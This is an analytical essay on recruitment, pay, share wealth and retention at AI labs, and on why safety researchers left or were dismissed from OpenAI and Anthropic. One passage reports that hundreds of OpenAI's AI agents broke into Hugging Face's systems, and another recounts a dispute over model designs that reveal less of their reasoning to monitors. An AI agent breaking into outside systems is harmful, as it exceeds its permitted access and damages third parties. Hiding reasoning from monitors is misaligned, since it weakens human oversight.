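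Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview. Nick Lewis, who recruits for the company's commercial teams, described it in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025). He said Anthropic turns away even very strong candidates who don't share its mission. Interviewers need special training but only 30 days' experience at the company.

The questions in that interview are known mainly from anonymous accounts in the Axios article *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions, not a full script, which may explain the difference. Candidates also have to describe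 a moral quandary they have faced.

| Detail | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Pay levels are not negotiable | Dario Amodei |
| Every candidate has a culture interview | Nick Lewis |
| Anthropic helps with relocation and sponsors visas for eligible roles | Company careers page |
| The whole offer is final | One unnamed source |
| Interviewers ask about shares falling to zero | Unnamed applicants and a former employee |
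| The question is a later addition | Two unnamed former employees |

Posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that candidates were being asked the question in 2025, well before the company listed its shares.

Anthropic also lets some staff live outside the Bay Area and come to the office for one week a month, though most live in the area and come in regularly, according to the company's *Shape how AI meets the world*. About half of the technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning, so Anthropic can recruit from a much larger group than the few hundred people who already do technical safety research.

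### Advertised salaries

Anthropic advertises salary ranges but not the size of its share grants. Some of the jobs below are in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

| Post | Date | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research engineer | 2024 | $280,000–600,000 |
| Alignment role | January 2026 | $315,000–340,000 |
| Alignment research engineer or scientist | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
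| Staff software engineer | August 2026 | $320,000–405,000 |
| Staff software engineer | November 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |

The 2024 range comes from the advertisement *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*. The January range was on Anthropic's website, and the March range is from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), posted on an investor's job board. The August figures for software engineers are from Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026), and the November figures are from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

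The March alignment range is very close to what METR now advertises, so Anthropic's pay advantage over the best-funded nonprofits comes mostly from its shares. The ranges don't clearly show that the company pays alignment researchers lower salaries than its engineers. The much higher top figure for engineers in November may reflect more senior posts rather than a doubling of pay in three months.

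### Refusing to match Meta

In summer 2025, Meta set out to hire researchers from its rivals for a new "superintelligence" team. Its payouts reportedly reached $100 million (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). Shibu reports an offer of more than $200 million to one Apple researcher.

Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would not match such offers. He argued that someone whose name Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, happened to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Refusing also costs much less than matching an offer and raising colleagues' pay to the same level. If 100 people at one level each receive 1 million a year, raising them all to 10 million to keep one person would cost another 900 million a year. If the company matched only individual offers, everyone else would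 have a reason to seek one.

Other labs tried harder to keep staff. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop staff from joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist. Google DeepMind reportedly kept some researchers on full pay for 6 to 12 months while barring them from working for a competitor. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) includes both reports.

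Meta hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had both previously worked at Meta for years, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Amodei said that other employees turned Meta down, and that some wouldn't talk to Zuckerberg. He credited the mission, which he said money could not buy.

He may be right, but nobody has published how many people received offers or how much the offers were worth. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said none of his best people had accepted. Chief executives have a strong incentive to say this.

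Anthropic's shares gave people another reason to stay. In August 2025 the company was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion. It listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, nearly nine times as much. Each share gained less, because the company had issued new ones in between. But even if new shares had reduced each employee's stake by a quarter, a holding worth $15 million in August 2025 would have been worth about $100 million at the listing. Nobody could be sure of this in advance, but an employee who expected even part of that gain could turn down Meta without making a financial sacrifice.

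Moves between companies for nearly the same job are better evidence of how much mission matters. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 for a role that sounded almost identical to his old one. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a lab's commitment to safety might affect where researchers go. This is only one case, and neither company published what it paid him.

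### What the retention figures measure

The best-known evidence that Anthropic keeps its staff comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. Its figures are below, alongside newer ones from Zeki Data, a British data company.

| Employer | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki) |
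|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.7 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.2 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.2 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.1 | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire (2025) calculated the two-year retention rates from public LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own job dates and sometimes get them wrong or omit them. The rates cover all employees, including recruiters and salespeople. If departures were spread evenly over the two years, about 11 per cent of Anthropic's staff left each year, compared with about 18 per cent at OpenAI.

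The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. According to TechRepublic, SignalFire looked at people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was still small. If the group contained 150 people, chance could move the 80 per cent retention rate by about six percentage points in either direction. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warns that small headcounts and short histories make retention at start-ups hard to judge.

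The figure is also out of date. The employees it covers reached their second anniversary by early 2025, before Meta's campaign and most of the rise in Anthropic's value. At least four fifths of the people who worked there in September 2026 had joined since the start of 2025. These newer employees joined a much larger and richer company, so the early recruits' loyalty is a poor guide to theirs.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. It acknowledged that some of this was to be expected, because DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team. A new company also has few employees who are ready to leave.

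None of these figures isolates safety staff. Safety researchers at labs often have the same titles as colleagues who make the models more capable, such as research engineer or member of technical staff, so the two groups are hard to tell apart in public profiles. Anthropic had only 40 full-time-equivalent safety staff in the September 2025 count. If half of them left a company of 1,000, its overall retention rate would fall by only two percentage points.

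SignalFire (2026) did not publish new retention rates for individual labs. Zeki's figures from August 2026 cover 20,900 people at ten companies and exclude managers, interns and non-technical staff, which makes them more relevant to researchers, but they rely on public information and may miss some people. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Current and former DeepMind employees blamed the departures on low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to list. Zeki's researchers thought stricter publishing rules might also have contributed.

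A company's ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast it is growing. Suppose two companies with 100 staff each lose ten people in a year. One doubles in size and hires 110, a ratio of 11 to 1. The other grows by 10 per cent and hires 20, a ratio of 2 to 1, although its staff are just as likely to leave.

Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these rates imply that for every 100 such staff at the start of a year, Anthropic lost about 7 and OpenAI about 21. The exact numbers are unreliable because the growth rates are averages over several years, but Anthropic still has the lower rate of loss after the correction.

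SignalFire's ratio of 2.7 for Anthropic is much harder to believe. A company that doubles in a year while hiring 2.7 people for each one it loses must lose the equivalent of nearly 60 per cent of its original staff, which doesn't fit SignalFire's own retention rate. The firm may have defined engineers or departures differently for the two measures.

### Do recruits now come for the money?

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in August 2026, based on one unnamed source, that Amodei had expressed concern about new staff joining for the money instead of the mission. Many people online found this funny, and the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*.

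If Orosz is right about the pay, Amodei has more reason to worry. Suppose an engineer could earn 600,000 elsewhere and Anthropic offers 1 million in salary and shares. She will accept unless she dislikes the company enough to give up the extra 400,000 a year. Her acceptance is therefore almost no evidence of her motives, whereas taking a lower-paid nonprofit job would be good evidence.

Rapid growth adds to the problem. Anthropic gained more than 4,000 employees in under two years, roughly four times the number of full-time equivalents in the whole safety field in 2025. Many of the new jobs were in sales, finance and other work that the field's headcount leaves out, and plenty of people outside the field also care about its aims. But Anthropic could not have filled all those jobs with people who had already chosen safety work at lower pay. The share of committed employees may have fallen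 even as their number rose.

### What the share listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing investors sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day.

Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million, and nearly 600 more than $100 million. Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose individual holdings, so outsiders can't confirm this. Taxes and vesting reduce what employees can spend.

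Employees can sell their shares only gradually. They could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, due early in 2027. After that, most must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many of them 60, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Someone with $10 million in vested shares at the offer price could raise about $4.5 million before tax within months of the listing, equal to about eleven years of a $400,000 salary.

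These limits on sales do little to keep people in their jobs. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that they also cover former employees, so a researcher can't escape them by resigning. If she resigns, though, she normally loses her unvested shares.

Wealth can make people more willing to act on their opinion of the company, good or bad. Suppose a researcher would give up a tenth of her total wealth, including future earnings, to work on what she believes in. If she believes in Anthropic's work, a rival can hire her away for a little over 500,000 when she has 5 million, but has to offer more than 5 million when she has 50 million. If she has come to think Anthropic is doing harm, 2 million in unvested shares might keep her there when she has 5 million but would not when she has 50 million.

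A rich employee can also stay and refuse a task, or insist on delaying a product, without worrying about her mortgage. Managers will take her threat to resign more seriously if she can afford to carry it out. But her remaining shares lose value if the delay hurts the company. Critics raised this conflict of interest when Carlsmith joined.

Before the listing, the prospect of wealth probably discouraged people from leaving. Andrew Benson, the head of Hill, told CNN that Anthropic had very few departures because employees knew what leaving could cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. The researchers Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon were among those who left anyway. In 2025 the company let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, up to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers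 are poised to become millionaires this month*. If Benson is right, these sales led few people to leave, but $2 million is much less than many employees now have.

Benson also noted that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 has probably gained more than a senior one who joined in early 2026. The listing therefore gives the most freedom to people who joined when the company was smaller and its financial success much less certain. If many of them leave to start nonprofits or do independent research, the wider field could gain experienced supervisors, and Anthropic could lose some of its most committed staff.

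Other employers in San Francisco will be affected even if no one resigns. The typical home there sold for $1.7 million in October 2026, nearly 19 per cent more than a year earlier, and estate agents expect Anthropic's staff to push demand up further. Nonprofits there will then have to pay more to attract the same recruits.

### Three experiments on pay and motivation

Nobody has randomly offered AI researchers different salaries to see who applies. Economists have run similar experiments with public service jobs in poorer countries and found that better rewards don't always deter committed people.

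In 2011 a Mexican government programme recruited about 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly varied the salary announced at different recruitment sites. Some sites offered 3,750 pesos a month and others 5,000, a third more. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores, and they scored no lower on a questionnaire about commitment to public service. Candidates were also more likely to accept the better-paid jobs, and the results implied an elasticity of labour supply of about 2.

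Deserranno (2019) found the opposite effect on motivation in *Financial Incentives as Signals*. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting health promoters in Ugandan villages where the job was new and earnings were uncertain. Each village randomly received an advertisement giving a low, middle or high figure for expected earnings. Higher figures attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. But people took them as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping others were less likely to apply. Among those hired, such people stayed longer and performed better.

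*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied advertised career prospects instead of pay. When the government recruited for a new health post in 48 districts, its posters stressed the chance of promotion in half of the districts and service to the community in the other half. Applicants in the career-poster districts cared less about helping others on average, but the ablest of them cared as much as the ablest applicants elsewhere, and the recruiters chose from among the ablest. Health workers hired through the career posters made 29 per cent more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas was about 25 per cent lower.

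The Mexican and Ugandan results may differ because applicants in Mexico knew more about the jobs. In Uganda, the job was new and the pay was one of the few clues to what it was like. The Mexican posts were clearly government jobs in poor areas, so a higher salary was less likely to change what people thought the work was for. The studies also measured motivation differently, and applicants for a public job may exaggerate their public spirit on a questionnaire.

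The Zambian study adds that an employer can attract more self-interested applicants without hiring them. This works only if enough strong candidates are also committed and the employer can identify them. Anthropic may be able to do this for a small alignment team that attracts many applicants. It would be much harder across thousands of jobs, some of which need rare skills.

The Ugandan mechanism could operate at Anthropic too. Researchers already know a great deal about the company, so they learn less from its pay than Ugandan villagers learned from the advertisement. But a safety researcher who reads about fortunes of $100 million may conclude that Anthropic has become an ordinary technology company, and apply elsewhere. If so, Anthropic would lose some of the people it most wants by paying more, even as the total number of applicants rose.

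These results are a limited guide to Anthropic because its pay is so much higher. A third more on a modest salary may decide whether a family can live comfortably, while an Anthropic engineer chooses between employers that would all make her rich. The experiments tested the effect of offering applicants higher rewards, so they don't show what happens when existing staff suddenly become wealthy. They also didn't measure whether someone would support a safety decision that cost them a fortune, which matters most for Amodei's worry. That is harder to measure than household visits, because such a decision may come once in a career or never.

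### Can an interview detect motivation?

The question about worthless shares is meant to measure this, but a candidate loses nothing by giving the answer the interviewer wants. One person wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the shares fell to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the reply. A very committed researcher with children and a mortgage might feel the same way.

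Candidates can also practise, and Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. The founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that this makes sense when the new job pays $200,000 more. At those prices, the coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points. Much of it is technical practice, but Leonstaff, which sells such services, tells engineers that they often fail Anthropic's process because they haven't rehearsed for the values round. Leonstaff has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published evidence on how much the coaching helps.

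A calculation with invented numbers shows what it could do. Suppose 40 per cent of otherwise suitable candidates are strongly motivated by the mission.

| Situation | Motivated candidates who pass | Other candidates who pass | Motivated share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No culture interview | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Nobody has coaching | 80% | 40% | 57% |
| Other candidates have coaching | 80% | 70% | 43% |
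| As above, and some motivated candidates fail for being frank | 60% | 70% | 36% |

The interview is useful, though far from perfect, when candidates haven't been coached. Coaching removes almost all of its value to the company, and if interviewers also reject people for admitting that they care about money, the company would do better to skip the interview. The question can still help, because some candidates may take it as a serious warning about what could happen to their shares and withdraw.

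Past sacrifice is harder to fake. A candidate may have worked at a nonprofit for three years at half the pay, or left a job over a safety dispute, before applying to Anthropic. Former colleagues can help confirm such an account. However, many good engineers have never faced such a choice.

The company's donation scheme may select for motivation better than any question does. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic matches them three to one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, matched one to one. With vested shares worth $4 million, an early employee who gave the maximum would direct $8 million to charity, and a later one $2 million. The match benefits only employees who want to give, so it makes the job more attractive to generous people. Generous people aren't necessarily concerned about AI, though, and the less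 favorable terms for later hires have probably weakened the effect since 2024.

Pledging shares to charity can also give employees some influence over the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, reports that staff hold a special class of shares that carry votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that these pledges are not binding.

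Anthropic is well placed to test whether its culture interview works. If it has kept the interviewers' ratings, it could compare them with what employees do now that they can sell shares: who leaves and for what kind of work, who gives money away, and who objects to a profitable product on safety grounds. If the ratings predicted none of this, they would mostly reflect how well people had prepared.

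## Why safety researchers leave OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the evidence on why safety researchers leave comes from posts, essays and interviews by people who left. Company-wide retention figures don't show their reasons. None of the people discussed below publicly gave pay as their main reason for resigning. They objected to how their employer treated safety work, how it made money, or the race between labs. But people who leave for a better offer rarely explain their decision publicly, so these accounts probably understate the role of pay.

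### Departures from OpenAI, 2024 to early 2026

In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their resignations within hours of each other in May 2024. By the end of that week OpenAI had closed the team and was moving some of its members to other work, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. Press reports later said the team never received its promised share of computing power.

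Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that six other people known for their concerns about AI safety had left OpenAI in the previous few months. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking information. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, gave the members other jobs and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, have since left, but gives no reason for either departure.

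The table lists the OpenAI leavers whose reasons are best known.

| Person | Departure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI approached human ability |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Safety had come second to products, and his team struggled to get computing power |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Wanted more independence and more freedom to publish |
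| Steven Adler | Announced January 2025 | Thought the labs' race was a very risky gamble |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT |
| David Robinson | Autumn 2026 | Thought OpenAI's culture of trial and error had become too dangerous |

Fortune (2025) covered Adler's departure. Hitzig, a research scientist, announced hers in a newspaper article. According to Tech Brew (2026), she thought users had confided in ChatGPT to an unprecedented degree, and she compared OpenAI's course to Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected commercial pressure to weaken those promises. Her objection had little to do with losing control of advanced AI, so whether hers counts as a safety departure depends on how broadly one defines safety.

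Leike complained partly about computing power, which is an ordinary working condition. Suppose a researcher valued her lab's mission and conditions at 50,000 a year when she joined, but values them at minus 50,000 after losing most of her computing power. She now needs 100,000 a year more to stay. The company could give her that raise or restore her computing power, though restoring it may cost far more. Neither would have done much to keep Kokotajlo, who no longer trusted the people in charge.

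### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had pushed the company to keep its models' reasoning visible. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang, that urged companies to keep such checks possible.

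Most of what outsiders know about the events comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal for the companies to agree not to use them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

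In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate the break-in and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings at the same hour.

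| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | No, and they never shared confidential information outside the company | Yes, but it has not published details |
| Why did they lose their jobs? | They had raised safety concerns and worked closely with outside groups | A significant breach of trust, unrelated to raising concerns |
| Was it wrong to use Signal? | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
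| What about Wang's access to an executive's email? | OpenAI gave it to her for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly opening the executive's inbox. By her account in Financial Express, her phone's mail app mixed that inbox with her own, and she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (post reproduced in The Indian Express, 2026). Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source.

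The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, set clear rules for working with external safety groups, and keep its promise to let in outside evaluators. OpenAI answered the next day that it had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

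Neither side disputes that the three had openly criticised the direction of AI development, that at least some of them used disappearing messages with an outside researcher, or that dealing with outsiders was part of Korbak's job. The available evidence does not show OpenAI's motive. Researchers who campaign with outside groups are the most likely to annoy managers, but they also handle sensitive material in conversations with outsiders more often than their colleagues do, so a genuine leak investigation would probably reach them early. Because the messages were set to disappear, some of the chats that could show who is right may no longer exist. Balesni seemed unsure afterwards. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he says part of him wishes it had been only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

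OpenAI's past made many observers sceptical. In April 2024, Aschenbrenner also lost his job over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claims OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds that claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but also accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal.

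Whatever the motive, the dismissals can affect the people who remain. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in the matter, and current staff have said little publicly, which could be because they are afraid or because they trust the company's account.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI in a letter on 29 October to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to answer their questions by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they also cited a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to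 meet release dates.

In November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio reports that under the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, employees who aren't on a pre-approved list can contact the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. This offers little reassurance to employees who want to raise a concern without the company knowing.

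### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson's resignation became public at almost the same time, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused it. OpenAI said he had left the week before the news broke on 2 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's report did not connect his resignation to the dismissals.

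Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the company's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an Atlantic essay, he argued that releasing systems, finding problems and then fixing them guarantees occasional failures, and that these grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

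An OpenAI leader who left after three and a half years had considered staying to press for changes in culture and staffing. But he and his colleagues were so busy developing and testing models that they had little time for anything else, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. He concluded that pressure on the labs had to come partly from outside.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

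Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. In his farewell letter, he warned that the world was in peril, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, which could be a criticism of Anthropic, of himself or of people in general. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

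Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September 2026, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic in online posts of gambling with people's lives by racing towards AI that improves itself. One of the posts had more than 125 million views. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

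Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he feared that it would have to cut corners as the race intensified. OpenAI could have met Leike's complaint by giving his team more computing power, but Anthropic could meet Coxon's only by leaving the race or persuading its rivals to slow down.

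Coxon was also not a safety researcher. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had been at Anthropic only four months. His case is evidence that concern about AI risk can drive away people who make models more capable, but it is weaker evidence about safety teams. Sharma did lead a safety team, but he wrote little in his letter about what Anthropic could have done to keep him.

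### Leaving or objecting from within

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Loyal people tend to try voice for longer. Their objections also carry more weight if managers believe they might leave.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter that demanded his return and threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days. Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed, according to Transformer, and all four had left by May 2024. Seeing nearly all their colleagues support a leader whom some of the four distrusted probably made objecting from within look unlikely to work.

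*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, is a later example of voice. Employees of the major labs called for governments to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which would imply a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. The 2025 headcount found only 85 full-time equivalents in technical safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. Even if that count missed most of the safety staff, most of the signatories must do other work.

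In September, after Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. The letter, the resignation and METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in all came within about two months, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the endorsements. Coxon described METR's report as a shock and resigned days after reading it.

Researchers who agree about the danger can still make opposite choices about whether to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed when Coxon left. Yet he publicly called Coxon correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI.

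A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when a dissatisfied researcher might do the same. Suppose she would give 2 million to see her company change course. She thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of achieving this by objecting internally and a 5 per cent chance by resigning publicly. If she leaves or is dismissed, she loses unvested shares worth 1 million. The table shows the expected value of each choice compared with saying nothing.

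| Choice | If objecting carries a 5% risk of dismissal | If it carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Object from within | 150,000 | −50,000 |
| Resign and speak out | −900,000 | −900,000 |

When the risk of dismissal rises, staying silent replaces objecting as her best choice. She still doesn't resign, because she would then be certain to lose her shares. A company that frightened its safety staff could see fewer objections but no more departures, so its retention figures would still look healthy. If she had only 50,000 in unvested shares, she would object even at the higher risk.

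The calculation leaves out people who want to stop taking part, whether or not their leaving changes anything. Coxon said he decided to leave because he felt he could no longer be part of the work, and only later decided to speak publicly. The calculation also treats a researcher's chance of success as fixed. A researcher who has raised the same problem three times without result will lower her estimate, and at some point a job elsewhere looks more useful.

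### What leaving costs

Coxon said that Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before any shares vested. He left two months short of that, so he received none. He would have reached six months shortly before the company listed its shares. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he still has shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry.

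From 2019 or earlier until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and told the journalist Kelsey Piper about the terms. After she published them in Vox, OpenAI dropped the requirement and told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements they had signed.

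The two conditions work differently. Suppose a company grants a recruit shares worth 2.4 million that vest over four years, or 50,000 a month, and the share price stays the same. The first six months' worth vests at the end of the sixth month, and the rest vests monthly.

| Resigns after | Vested shares | Gain from waiting two more months | Cost of refusing a non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
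| 4 months | 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 6 months | 300,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 years | 1,200,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 4 years | 2,400,000 | 0 | 2,400,000 |

Vesting mainly affects when people leave. Employees have the strongest reason to wait just before their first shares vest, and many will probably leave soon after a vesting date. New grants and a rising share price can delay departures for years. Employees who have left can speak freely about anything that isn't confidential.

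A non-disparagement agreement mainly affects what people say. Refusing to sign costs the most after a long career, so the agreement silences the employees who know the most. It may also lead some people to stay and object, since they could not criticize the company after leaving. The silence of someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

Google DeepMind reportedly bars departing staff from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months, while keeping them on full pay. This matters mainly for staff in London, because California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Researchers' knowledge of current models goes out of date while they wait, though depending on the agreement's wording, they may be free to take a university or government job in the meantime. The agreement doesn't forbid criticism, but researchers may prefer to wait until they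 are off the payroll. Public profiles may also continue to list them as DeepMind employees for up to a year after they stop work.

### Why a list of resignations does not measure turnover

The retention rate is

retention rate = starting staff who are still there at the end / all starting staff

A list of resignations doesn't show what share of the safety staff left. A headcount in September 2025 put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15 full-time equivalents. If that was right and all of them worked full-time, dismissing three people removed a fifth of the staff in a day. But the count excluded employees who spend only part of their time on safety, so the true share was probably well below a fifth. If 100 people there did safety work, for example, it was 3 per cent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the total number of people who work on safety.

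The retention rate also leaves out people who arrive and leave within the period. Suppose a team starts the year with 40 researchers, loses eight of them, hires 30 more and loses five of those. Its retention rate is 80 per cent, although 13 people have left. An annual figure counted from January would not include Coxon's four months at Anthropic.

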